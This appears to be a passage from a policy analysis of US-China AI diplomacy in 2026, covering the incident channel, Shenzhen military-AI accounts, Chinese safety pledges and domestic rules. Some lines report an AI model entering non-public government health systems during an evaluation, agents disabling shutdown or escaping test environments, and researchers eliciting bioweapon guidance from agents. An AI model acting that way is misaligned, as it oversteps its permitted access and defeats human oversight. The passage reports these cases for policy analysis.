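The two governments then put the dialogue under their trade negotiations, almost the opposite of what Sun had suggested. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead those negotiations, also lead the AI dialogue, and they held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit the same week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence bulletin, announced the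 results: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another round in November, and a "communication channel for AI-related incidents".

The American version matched on these points but differed on the name. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The US administration also described the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, although the Chinese commerce ministry had already counted the September session. These differences are mostly harmless, but they show that the two sides had not settled on a common text.

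The two sides also described the dialogue's purpose differently. On 24 September Xi said at the White House that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote in a post about that day's talks that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*). Four days later Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have the central role.

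Bessent has been more specific than either president. In September he mentioned possible protocols on AI agents that nobody can control and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). China's public summary does not list these subjects, so for now they are only on the American agenda.

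Putting trade negotiators in charge of the AI dialogue has advantages, because He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, while the officials who met in Geneva never met again. But the dialogue now depends on the state of trade relations. Beijing cut off several lines of communication in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it has since suspended nuclear talks. It could also suspend the AI dialogue during a fight over tariffs.

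### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel may be the most practical result of the 2026 meetings, because it deals with events rather than principles. Bessent describes it as a direct way for either government to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. For the channel to work, the two governments must settle at least four things before they first use it.

| Requirement | Question to answer | What was public by late November 2026 |
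|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents call for a warning? | Only the words "serious" and "AI-related" |
| Staff | Who sends and receives warnings, at any hour? | Nothing beyond the two leaders of the dialogue |
| Domestic reporting | How does each government learn of an incident inside a company? | Nothing |
| Follow-up | What does each side do after an alert? | Nothing |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) likewise found no public information on the channel's staff, alert threshold or follow-up. The governments may have agreed on some of these points privately. But on 10 November Bessent still spoke of "establishing" the channel, and on the day of the Shenzhen summit Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report, said the governments were expected to settle the details in the coming days.

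OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese province, the details of the promises between China and the United States would have mattered.

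The first difficulty would be setting the threshold for reporting. Nobody was hurt and no records leaked, so an official in Washington might decide that the incident was too small to report. An official in Beijing who found an American company's software inside a government system would probably disagree. To include this case, the threshold would have to cover any unauthorised entry into the other country's government systems, not only damage, and that would produce many more calls.

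The US government could tell China about an AI incident only if the developer noticed it and reported it to Washington. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no channel to the Chinese government. China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but a model can behave dangerously without causing one.

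Even a prompt call might not be believed. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (summarised by EconoTimes) that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government whose hackers had been caught could also falsely blame a runaway model. The caller would need to give some evidence, such as the time of the intrusion, the addresses the model used and proof that the company had shut it down, but those details might reveal how the model works or how the company monitors it.

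LaRoche cites the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. One of their agreements, from 1971, shows that the basic rules can be short. The two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to render it harmless. The agreement was legally binding, and it defined both which incidents counted and what the governments had to do about them. The September announcement defines neither, although AI incidents are harder to define than a nuclear explosion.

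A channel also depends on officials being willing to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing might treat an AI warning differently, since it would ideally come before a dispute rather than during one. Regular test calls between named duty officers would help, and would reveal nothing about either country's models.

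Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to hinder them. The two sides could exchange views on a list of ten hypothetical incidents, each marking the ones it would want to be told about. Their differences would show where the reporting threshold needed refining.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Xi and Trump held their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should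 involve humans, Bessent says*.

In the Chinese text of China's readout, which Xinhua released and the Cyberspace Administration reposted, Xi says that the two countries "should" (应当) strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention military decisions. Xi's statement on AI comes at the end of a paragraph of his own points, after Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. A later paragraph records what the two sides agreed to do, which is to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and it does not mention AI.

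The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), translates Xi's sentence faithfully but leaves out Trump's call, which the Chinese text includes, for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能). The Chinese text uses the American term when reporting Trump's remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's.

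The two accounts differ in three ways. Bessent describes an agreement, while the readout gives Xi's view of what both countries should do. Bessent's version is about the armed forces, while Xi's covers all AI and names no particular use. Bessent wants humans "involved", which is weaker than Xi's "control", because an officer who only watches a screen is involved but does not control the system.

Bessent's own two versions also differ greatly. If a commander approved an operation and released 200 drones, which then found and attacked their targets without further human approval, the operation would satisfy the rule about major operations, because a human was involved before it began. The rule that a human must be involved in *any* military decision that AI makes would require someone to take part in each choice of target. The first version would permit most of the autonomous weapons that governments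 have debated in Geneva, and the second would restrict them more than China's own proposal there.

Trump's descriptions were different again. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have some limits, at least minimal ones, but when the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He told Fox News that the two countries would work together on reasonable rules, according to *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from Taiwan's UDN. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that he said at a press conference on 20 November that he had agreed with Xi to develop AI safety rules jointly. He had told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. These statements can be reconciled, because rules made by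 two governments need not be "globalist", but he is not reported to have mentioned military decisions in any of them.

VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions. He said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations.

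Bessent is still a good witness in one respect, because he was at the meeting. UDN lists him among the American officials there and He Lifeng among the Chinese. Neither list includes a defence minister, but Xi and Trump command their countries' armed forces and could have made such a promise without one. Chinese officials had also said similar things before. In March, the defence ministry's spokesman insisted on human primacy in military AI.

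A promise like the one Bessent described probably did come up, and Xi may well have agreed with it in general terms. But China has shown no sign that it wants others to hold it to the promise. Beijing published the nuclear sentence within a day of Lima, whereas after Shenzhen it published a broader sentence as Xi's opinion. Until a Chinese official confirms Bessent's version, it is best treated as an American claim about a political commitment, and the American side has not settled on its wording.

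### The November session and the G20 summit

According to another UDN report, by 21 November the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November and held several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda and participants. Neither government is known to have published an account of the session, so it is uncertain whether it took place. A postponement would not mean much by itself, since both sides had promised only a month, not a specific date. But a session without any announced result would leave the incident channel as it was in September.

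The two presidents plan to meet again in December, when the United States hosts the summit of the Group of Twenty large economies (CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*). Neither government has publicly said it plans an AI agreement for the summit. The action plan promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious place for one. Even one sentence on military AI, published by both governments, would settle most of the doubt about Bessent's account.

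### A trap, or a complaint about chips?

Sullivan attributes China's caution to a belief in Beijing that proposed limits on AI are a trap. That concern is understandable if the United States is ahead. A limit on how capable models may become could preserve the American lead, and inspections would show American officials how far behind Chinese laboratories were. If Washington later abandoned the deal, it would resume competition with an advantage.

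China's complaint about export controls gives some grounds for this suspicion. At the Lima meeting that produced the nuclear promise, Xi criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department extended the controls by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, which they had been able to rent in other countries. China's foreign ministry called the rule a classic case of economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

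The Treasury Department, whose secretary leads the AI dialogue, directed and wrote that rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". A Chinese official could reasonably find that last claim hard to believe, because Bessent oversees both policies.

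American officials have their own argument for restricting chip exports. They accuse Chinese entities of stealing American AI technology on an industrial scale, and say Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks. From that point of view, it would make little sense to sell advanced chips to a rival while asking it for restraint. The export controls also give the United States something to trade, although it has not offered to relax them in return for safety rules.

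Both explanations work best for why China might refuse limits on capability, such as a ceiling on the size of its models or a test whose results went to Washington. They are much less convincing for the promises that the two governments have discussed. A rule that a person must order a nuclear strike disadvantages the weaker side in AI no more than the stronger, and China accepted it on the same day that Xi complained about chips. A hotline does not preserve anyone's lead either. China would not need more chips to explain what it means by human control, or to name the office that would answer an American warning.

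In November 2026, the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the chip rule, and the two sides kept preparing for the dialogue afterwards. So far, China seems to treat the export controls more as a grievance to raise alongside AI safety than as a condition for discussing it. They would become a condition if Beijing refused to staff the incident channel until Washington withdrew the rule.

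## Company safety pledges and China's domestic AI rules

None of China's promises to other governments would stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model. Domestic law could, and China enforces binding AI rules, but these mainly protect political order, personal data and users of AI products. As of early December 2026, no rule in force appears to require developers to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, or to hold back a model that fails such a test. Company pledges and official guidance mention these dangers, but both are voluntary.

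### Two sets of company promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company promises separate from the governments' texts. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

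Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The Alliance is a consortium guided by the industry ministry. Zhipu signed again, along with Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the first list of signatories.

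| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Chinese commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | Internal and external tests for severe threats | Tests before each release or update, with attention to fields such as education, health care and finance |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Companies define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable | Companies define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
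| If a model crosses the threshold | Follow a plan set in advance | No clause |
| Halting development | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No clause |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework, and report what models can and cannot do | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about models' abilities, limits and risks |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
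| Deadline | Publish the framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |

The Seoul commitments and the Chinese commitments have a lot in common, and Singer finds some of the wording identical. But they differ on what a company must do if it discovers, a week before launch, that its new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have decided whether that risk is intolerable. If it is, and no safeguard fixes the problem, the company has promised not to release the model. Under the Chinese commitments, the company would have to test the model and note the risk in its documentation, but could then release it.

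Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have seen red lines as too restrictive when they wanted to show that they welcomed AI, after a crackdown on technology companies had hurt the economy for years. The Chinese text covers the protection of data and infrastructure more thoroughly than the Seoul one. It also commits its signatories to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots, and to share the results.

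Neither set of promises is law, but the Chinese set may influence its signatories more than its wording suggests because a ministry backs it. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020 the Alliance's working groups drafted a self-discipline pledge and recommendations that later formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### What the signatories have published

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by the second half of 2025. It calls compliance in the rest of the world "patchy". A second round of the Chinese pledge, at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not take part.

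The research firm SemiAnalysis has since searched for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It included only results that it could match to a particular model, but its definition of a safety result was generous, since a test of toxic language or privacy counted as much as a test of dangerous abilities.

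| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Seven of the nine companies, all but Moonshot and StepFun, were among the first signatories of the Chinese pledge. The count is an imperfect measure of whether they kept it. Almost four years of the releases counted came before the pledge, and signatories promised to disclose "safety and security governance measures", which may not include test results. Companies may also have run private tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The more telling result is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

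In November 2026, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of one of its models. Concordia, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance so that it would not depend on the results. This is close to the outside testing that a group of governments, not including China, backed at Bletchley Park. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation voluntarily and is free not to repeat it.

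The other main source of public tests is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it and Concordia published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered some of the same dangers as those of British and American evaluators, and the laboratory used the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a Geneva security centre. This requirement applies to the laboratory, but other developers need not adopt it.

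Companies also describe their safety work in general terms. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it red-teams its models throughout development and advises users to require human approval for an agent's significant actions. Outsiders can't check much of this without test results, and they have sometimes found problems before the companies did. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to produce biological weapons.

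### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In Chinese it calls itself a "network", which is more accurate. It brings together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner.

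The Association speaks for China in international discussions and advises the government. It uses an address and telephone number provided by Tsinghua. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that the Association had no dedicated staff or budget, although an official from China's planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. Singer and colleagues see few signs that it will take on domestic tasks such as testing models. It has no known authority to demand access to a model, delay a release or punish a company.

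Several of the network's members do test models. According to Singer and colleagues, the tests cover output that might damage China's image as well as dangerous knowledge of chemistry, and their quality is sometimes unclear. Because the members form a network, the government doesn't have to choose one institution to lead, but nobody is responsible if a dangerous model gets through.

The Association's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese companies' pledge had no such thresholds, and as far as reports show, the companies did not add any when they renewed it under the Association's name.

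The Association may have another route to influence through the standards committee TC260, which set up a working group on AI safety in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, and one of its vice-chairs, Wei Kai, are both leaders of the Association. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Unlike the Association's statements, a standard from this group could become a condition for releasing a product.

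### The rules that bind

China has no general AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for particular technologies and rely on existing cybersecurity and data laws for the rest. Many of the penalties therefore come from those older laws.

| Rule | In force since | Main risks | Penalty |
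|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Forbidden political content, discrimination, misuse of personal data | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings, then suspension of the service |
| Measures on labelling AI content | 1 September 2025 | People mistaking AI content for the real thing | Those in existing laws |
| Security standard for generative AI | 1 November 2025 | 31 listed risks, with political content first | No fine of its own, but regulators can refuse to register the service |
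| Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | 1 November 2025 | Late or hidden reports of attacks, leaks and failures | Those in existing laws, and heavier ones for concealment that causes serious harm |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Insecure networks and data | Fines of up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
| Measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to children | In the draft, the same as for generative AI |

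The 2023 measures are the centre of the system. They require a company to register any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before launch. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that this gives the government oversight of frontier development and a foundation for dealing with emergencies. The procedure does provide these, but the conditions that trigger it are a poor fit for catastrophic risk. A chatbot for teenagers needs an assessment because the public uses it. The measures exempt research and products not offered to the public in China, so a far more capable model used only inside a company's laboratory needs no assessment, even though a model that resisted its developers might do so there first.

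Under the security standard, at least 96 per cent of the training data a company checks must be "safe", and a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of test prompts likely to produce forbidden answers, according to the Kyrgyz news site 24.KG, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Companies must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The standard is formally only recommended, but companies can hardly ignore it because regulators use it when they decide whether to register a service.

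A 95 per cent refusal rate makes sense for political speech, where one stray answer does little damage, but it would be a poor test for biological weapons. A model could pass and still answer five out of every 100 requests for help with a pathogen.

The China Media Project reports that ten of the 17 companies behind the safety pledge helped to write the standard. The standard's effects are visible in models' answers. When the project asked DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, both replied by praising the government's work for ethnic groups.

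The labelling rules require visible marks on AI-generated content and hidden marks in its files, which help against fraud and fake news. The Cybersecurity Law gained its first clause on AI, which supports research and calls for better risk monitoring. But *AI Safety in China* describes the clause as a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers. The law's higher fines apply to network security failures.

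China's incident-reporting rules come closer to covering frontier risks. Most companies have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator about a serious cybersecurity incident. A hospital would have to report an attack if a Chinese AI agent broke into its computers, but the agent's developer would probably not have to report it if the agent disabled its own shutdown command during a test and caused no harm. TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 on grading and handling AI incidents, but they do not explicitly cover frontier risks.

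The July 2026 rules on human-like AI services show the government moving beyond political content. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as a significant expansion because it targeted addiction and psychological harm. According to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, a law firm's note, the draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment once a service passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The thresholds for the assessment were based on the number of users rather than the model's capability. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, reports that the final version bans AI partners for minors.

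### Severe risks in the voluntary texts

China's domestic texts discuss catastrophic AI risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 1.0, from September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that Version 2.0, released a year later, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid more attention to open-source models, whose safeguards users can remove. Version 2.0 also offered a way to grade risks. Sheehan and Singer stress that this version is not binding, though they think it may preview standards and perhaps regulations.

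TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026. It mentions models that resist shutdown and models that broke out of their test environments into real outside systems. It proposes research into agreed norms for catastrophic risks. According to the South Korean site OhmyNews, an appendix would give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and would require human approval for high-risk actions. The framework lists promoting innovation as its first aim. It also includes other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI, on the grounds that they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

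Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that TC260 issued the first two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. This is the most direct link between China's diplomacy and its domestic rules. The Initiative asked every country to promote testing based on risk levels and to keep AI controllable. The framework is China's own follow-up on the gravest risks, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

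The government may not consider these risks urgent. A state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China. That assessment predates the agent incidents of mid-2026. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

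### Drafts that could change the answer

Five developments in 2026 could bring severe risks under binding law.

In April the government issued the trial rules on ethics review. Companies and universities have to set up or hire a committee, and the draft required that committee to confirm that a technology would not endanger human life or undermine the social order, according to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A committee could use that duty to stop a project with dangerous biological uses. But its members would often be judging their own employer, and the duty is so general that two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same model.

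A policy on AI agents followed in May. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to improve how they detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. It also says users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Standard describes the policy as rules, while Mint describes it as guidelines, and neither report mentions a penalty.

The mandatory national standard on agents is more promising. The standards authority approved the project in July, and China Mobile, one of the 17 signatories of the safety pledge, is among the lead drafters. According to an article republished by Xinhua, the standard is meant to turn broad red lines into requirements that inspectors can test, and to address dangers such as agents exceeding their permissions or departing from what the user intended. If it required agents to obey a stop command, China would have a binding rule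 on one kind of loss of control, but only for agents offered to the public.

The draft export rules are the first Chinese proposal to set thresholds by what a model can do. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, sets out the criteria in his newsletter (*CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). The draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of frontier models. A model would count as frontier if it met any one of several thresholds, such as two trillion parameters or 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

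A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would "prevent misuse and abuse" and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports. China's international statements use similar language, but usually without the numbers this draft includes. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain. Because it covers only exports, it would also leave the danger within China. A company with a model that could copy itself and break out of a test environment could not send it abroad, but could keep building it and running it on its own servers. So far companies only have to register such exports in advance, a requirement that took effect immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

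A general AI law would be the obvious place for a duty to test frontier models. On 3 November the planning agency said it would speed up work on comprehensive legislation, though China still had no such law, as Caixin reported the next day. The agency plans to set safety standards for the whole life of a system and make developers disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. It gave no thresholds, but its plans include transition periods and sheltered trials to limit the burden on companies.

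### Able to regulate, but for what?

China's domestic rules show that the government can control its AI companies. In 2023, Chinese developers delayed chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. Regulators removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content in one three-month period, according to 24.KG. If the government can hold back a whole industry's products, it could surely require a few dozen developers to test their largest models for biological misuse.

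An obvious objection is that these rules protect interests other than safety. China requires the assessment before launch because chatbots might say something politically unacceptable, and the export draft would also help it keep valuable technology at home. Other governments can learn little from China's success in censoring chatbots about whether it would limit the abilities of a model that promised economic or military gains. The government could use the same tools for both, but content rules defend its authority, while limits on capability could slow companies that it wants to see catch up with the United States.

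The 2026 rules weaken this objection. A ban on AI partners for children does little for the Communist Party's security and takes customers away from companies, so Chinese regulators evidently act on non-political harms they consider real. That makes it more likely that they would respond to a serious accident with an AI agent, and the agent standard suggests that they have started to act before one happens in China.

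Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities would also be hard to run. Anyone can check whether a chatbot has refused a question, but finding out whether a model could really help with a pathogen takes specialists and secure laboratories. AI Frontiers considered China's evaluators far less mature than American and British ones in 2025. A mandatory test that nobody knows how to run well could give false reassurance. But this is a better reason for a modest rule than for no rule. China could begin by requiring its largest developers to report whatever tests they already run.

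Some other governments impose such duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and California requires developers to report critical incidents, including some involving loss of control. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so its government is poorly placed to criticise China on this point.

China already requires a public chatbot to be tested by its developer and registered by the regulator before launch. It could extend this procedure to severe risks by changing which models must pass, what the tests cover and how many failures are acceptable. China therefore lacks a rule on severe risks mostly because it has not made one a priority. The final text of the agent standard will be the first good evidence of whether that has changed, particularly if it specifies what happens to an agent that ignores an order to stop.

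## What the cases share, and how scholars explain the gap

China and the United States have both supported many texts on AI but accepted few duties under them. The table lists the main commitments, with ratings for obligation, precision and delegation, in that order. The precision ratings are only relative to the other texts listed, and a few are debatable.

| Commitment | Legal form | China | United States | Ratings | Reason |
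|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's own proposals (2022–2026) | Unilateral statements | Author | Not involved | None, low, none | No specific duty for China |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | None, low, none | Shared concerns, plan to meet again |
| Bletchley testing statement (2023) | Summit statement | Not in the group | Endorsed | None, moderate, none | Outside tests before and after release |
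| Seoul Declaration and annex (2024) | Summit declaration | Not in the group | Endorsed | None, low, none | General aims, network of institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Summit statement | Did not sign | Signed | None, moderate, none | Describes severe risks, sets no thresholds |
| Paris statement (2025) | Summit statement | Signed | Refused | None, low, none | Little on safety |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | None, low, none | Voluntary tools |
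| Resolution 78/265, safe AI (2024) | UN resolution | Accepted | Led | None, moderate, none | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Resolution 78/311, capacity-building (2024) | UN resolution | Led | Accepted | None, low, none | Help on agreed terms |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | UN resolution | Supports | Opposes global regulation | None, low, some | Scientists interpret evidence but monitor nobody |
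| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty, not in force | Could not sign | Signed, not ratified | High once in force, low, low | Broad duties, reports to other parties |
| WAICO agreement (2026) | Treaty | Ratified | Not a signatory | High once in force, low, low | Known duties concern the organisation |
| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | Summit text | Endorsed | Endorsed | None, low, none | General principles |
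| US declaration on military AI (2023) | Political declaration | Absent | Author | None, moderate, none | Legal reviews, testing, training |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Summit text | Declined | Endorsed | None, moderate, none | Human control of nuclear decisions |
| REAIM Pathways (2026) | Summit text | Declined | Declined | None, moderate, none | Audit trails, but visits are voluntary |
| Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58, military AI (2024, 2025) | UN resolutions | Yes to both | Yes, then no | None, low, none | Mostly further discussion |
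| Resolution 80/57, autonomous weapons (2025) | UN resolution | Abstained | Against | None, low, none | Looks ahead to negotiations |
| Resolution 80/23, AI in nuclear command (2025) | UN resolution | Abstained | Against | None, moderate, none | Names the systems, provides no checks |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons (2026) | Conference decision | Joined the consensus | Joined after helping to weaken it | None, low, none | An "instrument" of unknown legal force |
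| Lima nuclear promise (2024) | Leaders' statements | Agreed | Agreed | None, moderate, none | Names one decision, leaves "control" undefined |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Leaders' statements | Agreed | Agreed | None, low, none | No public threshold or staff |
| Shenzhen promise on military AI (2026) | American account of a meeting | Not confirmed | Claims an agreement | None, low, none | Wording not settled |

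### Where China signs and where it declines

China has supported 11 of the 15 entries with low precision, but only two of the eight with moderate precision. The United States has supported six of those eight. Its position has been less steady than China's, since both refusals came under the Trump administration, which objects to global AI rules in general.

The content of a text seems to have mattered more to China than who wrote it. China endorsed the vague Call to Action from a summit hosted by the Netherlands, a US ally, but abstained on the UN's more specific nuclear resolution. Authorship may still have played a part, since most of the more precise texts came from groups led by the United States or its allies.

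The two more precise texts that China did accept required little of it. Under Resolution 78/265, each government decides when testing is appropriate, and the Lima promise probably didn't change China's plans. China seems to avoid specific wording mainly when it would have to change what it does or disclose something to outsiders.

These cases can't show whether outside monitoring deters China from joining, because none of the texts lets an outside body inspect anything. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest because it provides for periodic reports, but China had no chance to sign it. China's record on other weapons is a better test.

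### A bid for influence

The Strategist explains China's declarations as a way to shape the world's rules while China catches up. Its evidence includes Xi's July 2026 complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which it interprets as an attack on American export controls. It criticizes the complaint because China's government itself treats data, markets and rare earths as security matters.

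If China's aim is influence, one would expect it to write its own texts, court developing countries and make its firmest promises where they win it support. The Global AI Governance Initiative, the capacity-building resolution, WAICO and the 5,000 training places all fit this pattern.

The pursuit of influence explains what China proposes better than what it refuses to support. China was one of only seven states to abstain when the full General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations. A government seeking easy goodwill from developing countries would have voted yes. The motive is also common, since the United States wrote and promoted its own declaration on military AI.

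Chinese scholars describe the same behaviour more favourably. Li and Li see China keeping its distance from rules made in the West. Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, told an April 2026 panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that regional and bilateral AI agreements were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", as quoted by MIRI. On that view, China is filling a gap left by existing agreements, although WAICO also adds another organisation to a fragmented field.

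### Sovereignty and distrust of verification

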